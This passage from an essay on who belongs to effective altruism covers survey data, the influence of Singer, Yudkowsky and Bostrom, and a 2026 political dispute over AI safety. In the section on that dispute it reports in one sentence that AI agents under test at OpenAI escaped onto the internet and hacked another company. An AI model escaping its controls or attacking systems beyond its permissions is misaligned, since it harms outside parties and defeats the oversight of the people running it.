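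The survey also asks what was important in getting people involved, and respondents can choose as many answers as they like. The share choosing LessWrong fell from 44% in 2014 to around 20% in 2017 and has stayed there. In 2024, 59% chose 80,000 Hours, 45% personal contact with effective altruists and 34% GiveWell. About 24% of men chose LessWrong, but only 11% of women did. Most members today therefore didn't come into EA through the rationalists, though a substantial minority still say LessWrong helped.

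Like LessWrong, Scott Alexander's blog, now called Astral Codex Ten, is a rationalist route into EA. It introduced 8.4% of respondents to EA in 2024, up from 4.4% two years earlier. However, about one in seven respondents had reached the survey through the blog. When Rethink Priorities left them out, the figure fell to 4.6%, so the apparent growth may come mostly from where people saw the survey link.

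GiveWell's figures, by contrast, probably understate its influence. *EA Survey 2022* lists GiveWell and LessWrong among the sources that had become less common as a first contact. But someone who reads GiveWell's research and donates every December may never visit a forum or be invited to take the survey. GiveWell could be introducing thousands of people to the ideas of effective altruism without introducing them to the community.

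Among individual thinkers, Singer is far ahead. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found him so influential that he "should probably be his own category". A year later, his name appeared in 17.6% of the comments describing the book, podcast or talk that had introduced people to EA. In 2024, Rethink Priorities found that, among people who had first heard of EA from a book, article or blog post and had given details, 35% mentioned Singer, 19% MacAskill and 3.7% Yudkowsky. The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander were also in the top five.

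Yudkowsky came third, but with fewer than ten mentions. The ranking understates his influence, because LessWrong was a separate answer and people who chose it often mentioned his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Of the 111 people who named a book, about 30% named MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, 21% Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, and 4.5% the Harry Potter novel. Rethink Priorities doesn't list Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the most commonly named books.

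*Superintelligence* could still have had a large effect. The survey asks how people found the movement, and Bostrom may have mattered more to people already in it, such as Karnofsky, whose priorities he helped to change. How people first found the movement is also a poor guide to who later gained influence. Someone who arrived through LessWrong in 2012 is probably more likely to run an organisation now than someone who arrived through a podcast in 2023.

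### Who says they belong?

Asking people whether they identify with the movement seems like the easiest test, but people have reasons to avoid a label, especially an unpopular one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 essay on expected value, later shared a house with him and is now his brother-in-law, but he insists that he isn't an effective altruist. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and Karnofsky's wife, told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Some members of the movement found her answer implausible, and one suggested it would be more candid to say that her husband was prominent in EA but that she only gave part of her income to effective charities.

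At the other extreme, Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". The company has real links to the movement, but thousands of people work there, and we can't infer what they all believe from who founded it. A denial like Daniela Amodei's is good evidence that someone doesn't want to speak for the movement, but weaker evidence that the movement didn't shape their thinking.

Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" before the movement had that name. In his 2007 essay "Scope Insensitivity", he described an experiment that asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. He wrote that anyone who wanted to be an effective altruist had to consider the zeros, not just their feelings about one struggling bird. Introductions to EA now make the same point.

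Some critics conclude that Yudkowsky is the movement's true father. MacAskill posted on LessWrong, so the phrase "effective altruism" may have reached Oxford that way. But the words are ordinary enough that more than one person could have combined them independently, and the people who voted on the Centre's name in 2011 had also considered alternatives such as "rational altruism". Even if they borrowed the phrase, Yudkowsky had used it in 2007 to describe a way of thinking, when no movement by that name existed.

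Bostrom also had earlier loyalties, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 for people who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. His institute later shared an office building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, but that doesn't make him a member of the movement. For both men the evidence on this test is indirect. They helped effective altruists, argued with them and influenced them, which they could have done either as members of the movement or as sympathetic outsiders.

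### Did the movement begin with poverty?

According to the usual history, effective altruism began as a way to help the world's poorest people and turned to AI later. The Economist tells it this way in a leader that the Hindustan Times ran in India as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It describes a "geeky way to make charitable giving more cost-effective" that grew into a movement making complex and sometimes bizarre moral calculations. In this history, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are latecomers whose ideas took over a movement other people had built.

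Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argued in 2023 that this gets the order wrong. In her view, the people who created EA were intensely interested in existential risk and transhumanism from the start, but presented the movement to the public as an effort to end poverty.

She has plenty of evidence about the founders. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped design its first logo. Ord credits Jason Matheny with introducing him to the measures economists use to compare health programmes, and Matheny was already arguing in 2006 that preventing extinction might be the cheapest way to save lives. Nick Beckstead co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 while developing the ideas for a thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future,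 though in interviews he talked about poverty.

In 2007 Carl Shulman, later an influential figure in EA, posted an essay on Felificia, a small forum for utilitarians, saying that badly designed AI was the greatest existential risk. He recommended two articles by Yudkowsky. Matheny was inclined to agree, but replied that people he had forwarded Yudkowsky's writing to were unimpressed by its informality. Shulman asked whether he had read Bostrom. Future effective altruists were therefore discussing both men two years before Giving What We Can began, and already found Bostrom easier to show to outsiders.

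Gleiberman's evidence about the founders' interests is strong, but it doesn't show that their work on poverty was a front. MacAskill has described going to five-hour seminars on superintelligence at Bostrom's institute in the early days. He thought that one more person there would achieve little, whereas Giving What We Can was getting results, so he spent his time on that. He also expected the book that came out of the seminars, *Superintelligence*, to sell one or two thousand copies, but it sold 200,000. He had known about the problem all along and had judged it less tractable, as many members do today.

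Early supporters did give their money to the poor, and Karnofsky publicly declined to recommend Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. The founders also wrote openly about their other interests, under their own names. Newspaper readers could still have got a misleading picture, and Gleiberman is right to object to histories that repeat it.

Both histories are therefore partly true. Existential risk was a concern among the founders from the beginning, but most members and donors put poverty first. Someone who joined in 2010 to buy mosquito nets can reasonably feel that the movement changed, and Ord can reasonably say that he was interested in extinction the whole time. Members still argue about this. One long-standing member wrote that the rationalists had played no part in EA's early days. Another called that clearly wrong and, judging by the survey evidence, was right.

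### One movement or seven?

Some critics don't think the boundary matters much. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the label TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They see these as one bundle of ideologies that share roots, many of the same people, and a hope that technology will transform or replace humanity.

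Bostrom and Yudkowsky both fit the label well. Bostrom was a transhumanist who posted on the Extropians' mailing list, and Yudkowsky founded an institute to bring about the singularity, the moment when machines would become far more intelligent than people. The label reflects a part of the movement's history that the usual story about poverty leaves out.

The label is much less useful for describing effective altruists in general. Someone relying on it would expect them to place most of the future's value in digital or other non-biological minds, but only about a quarter of those surveyed in 2022 did. A person who gives 10% of their salary to malaria charities fits the "EA" in the label, but may reject the ideas behind all the other letters.

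Other outsiders group fewer movements together. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* combines effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism into "ERL", and calls the popular versions a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas. The New Republic treats rationalism as a sister philosophy of EA but calls Yudkowsky a "movement figurehead", partly because his Harry Potter novel has recruited people to both.

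An October explainer by AFP, published in The Standard, describes rationalism as "a neighboring movement" that overlaps heavily with EA in members and ideas. The Economist goes further, saying that effective altruists "blended with" the online rationalists. AFP's description fits the evidence better, because the two movements have different websites, organisations and aims, and roughly four-fifths of EA Survey respondents don't count LessWrong among the things that drew them to EA. Among people who work on AI safety in Berkeley, though, "blended" may be about right.

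### The dispute of autumn 2026

These distinctions became politically important in September 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent his formative years among rationalists in London, resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The post got more than 100 million views, according to AFP. Three days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies broadly agreed.

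President Trump called the fears a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused groups linked to EA of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

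The following week, a memo attacking the movement circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump wrote the memo, which said that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo accused the movement of putting foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families, and named Amodei as one of the people who had built its network.

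The critics had some grounds for connecting AI safety with EA. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and donors from the movement helped to fund Anthropic. But the dispute encouraged even neutral writers to define the whole movement by its work on AI. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) introduces effective altruists as people who focus on reducing harm from AI. A French introduction, *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026), calls EA the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. Neither description does much to cover donors who have spent fifteen years buying mosquito nets. Robinson rejected this picture of the movement when he told AFP that EA was not the same thing as AI safety.

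AFP found members who were glad to have no official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought this was good, even if it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Other people do tell it, but they focus on different figures. A Spanish-language report in ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, credits MacAskill and Singer and mentions neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky. AFP's explainer includes Yudkowsky as the central figure of the neighbouring movement and leaves out Bostrom.

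The memo presents Singer as the movement's philosophical authority, an odd choice for an attack on fears about AI. Singer replies in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, that this exaggerates his importance, and he points to Ord and MacAskill instead. He says he has never been an AI doomer and has often objected to what he considers excessive attention to extinction among some effective altruists, though he thinks governments need to control AI.

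Singer also cites the 2024 survey to show that most members care about present suffering. The Spanish version of the column says that 61% of respondents would put the movement's resources towards relieving it and only 35% favoured long-term causes. But those figures are the average shares of money that respondents wanted to give to each, not the percentages of respondents who favoured each. His broader point still holds. He adds that worry about AI has grown a great deal since the survey, both inside and outside the movement.
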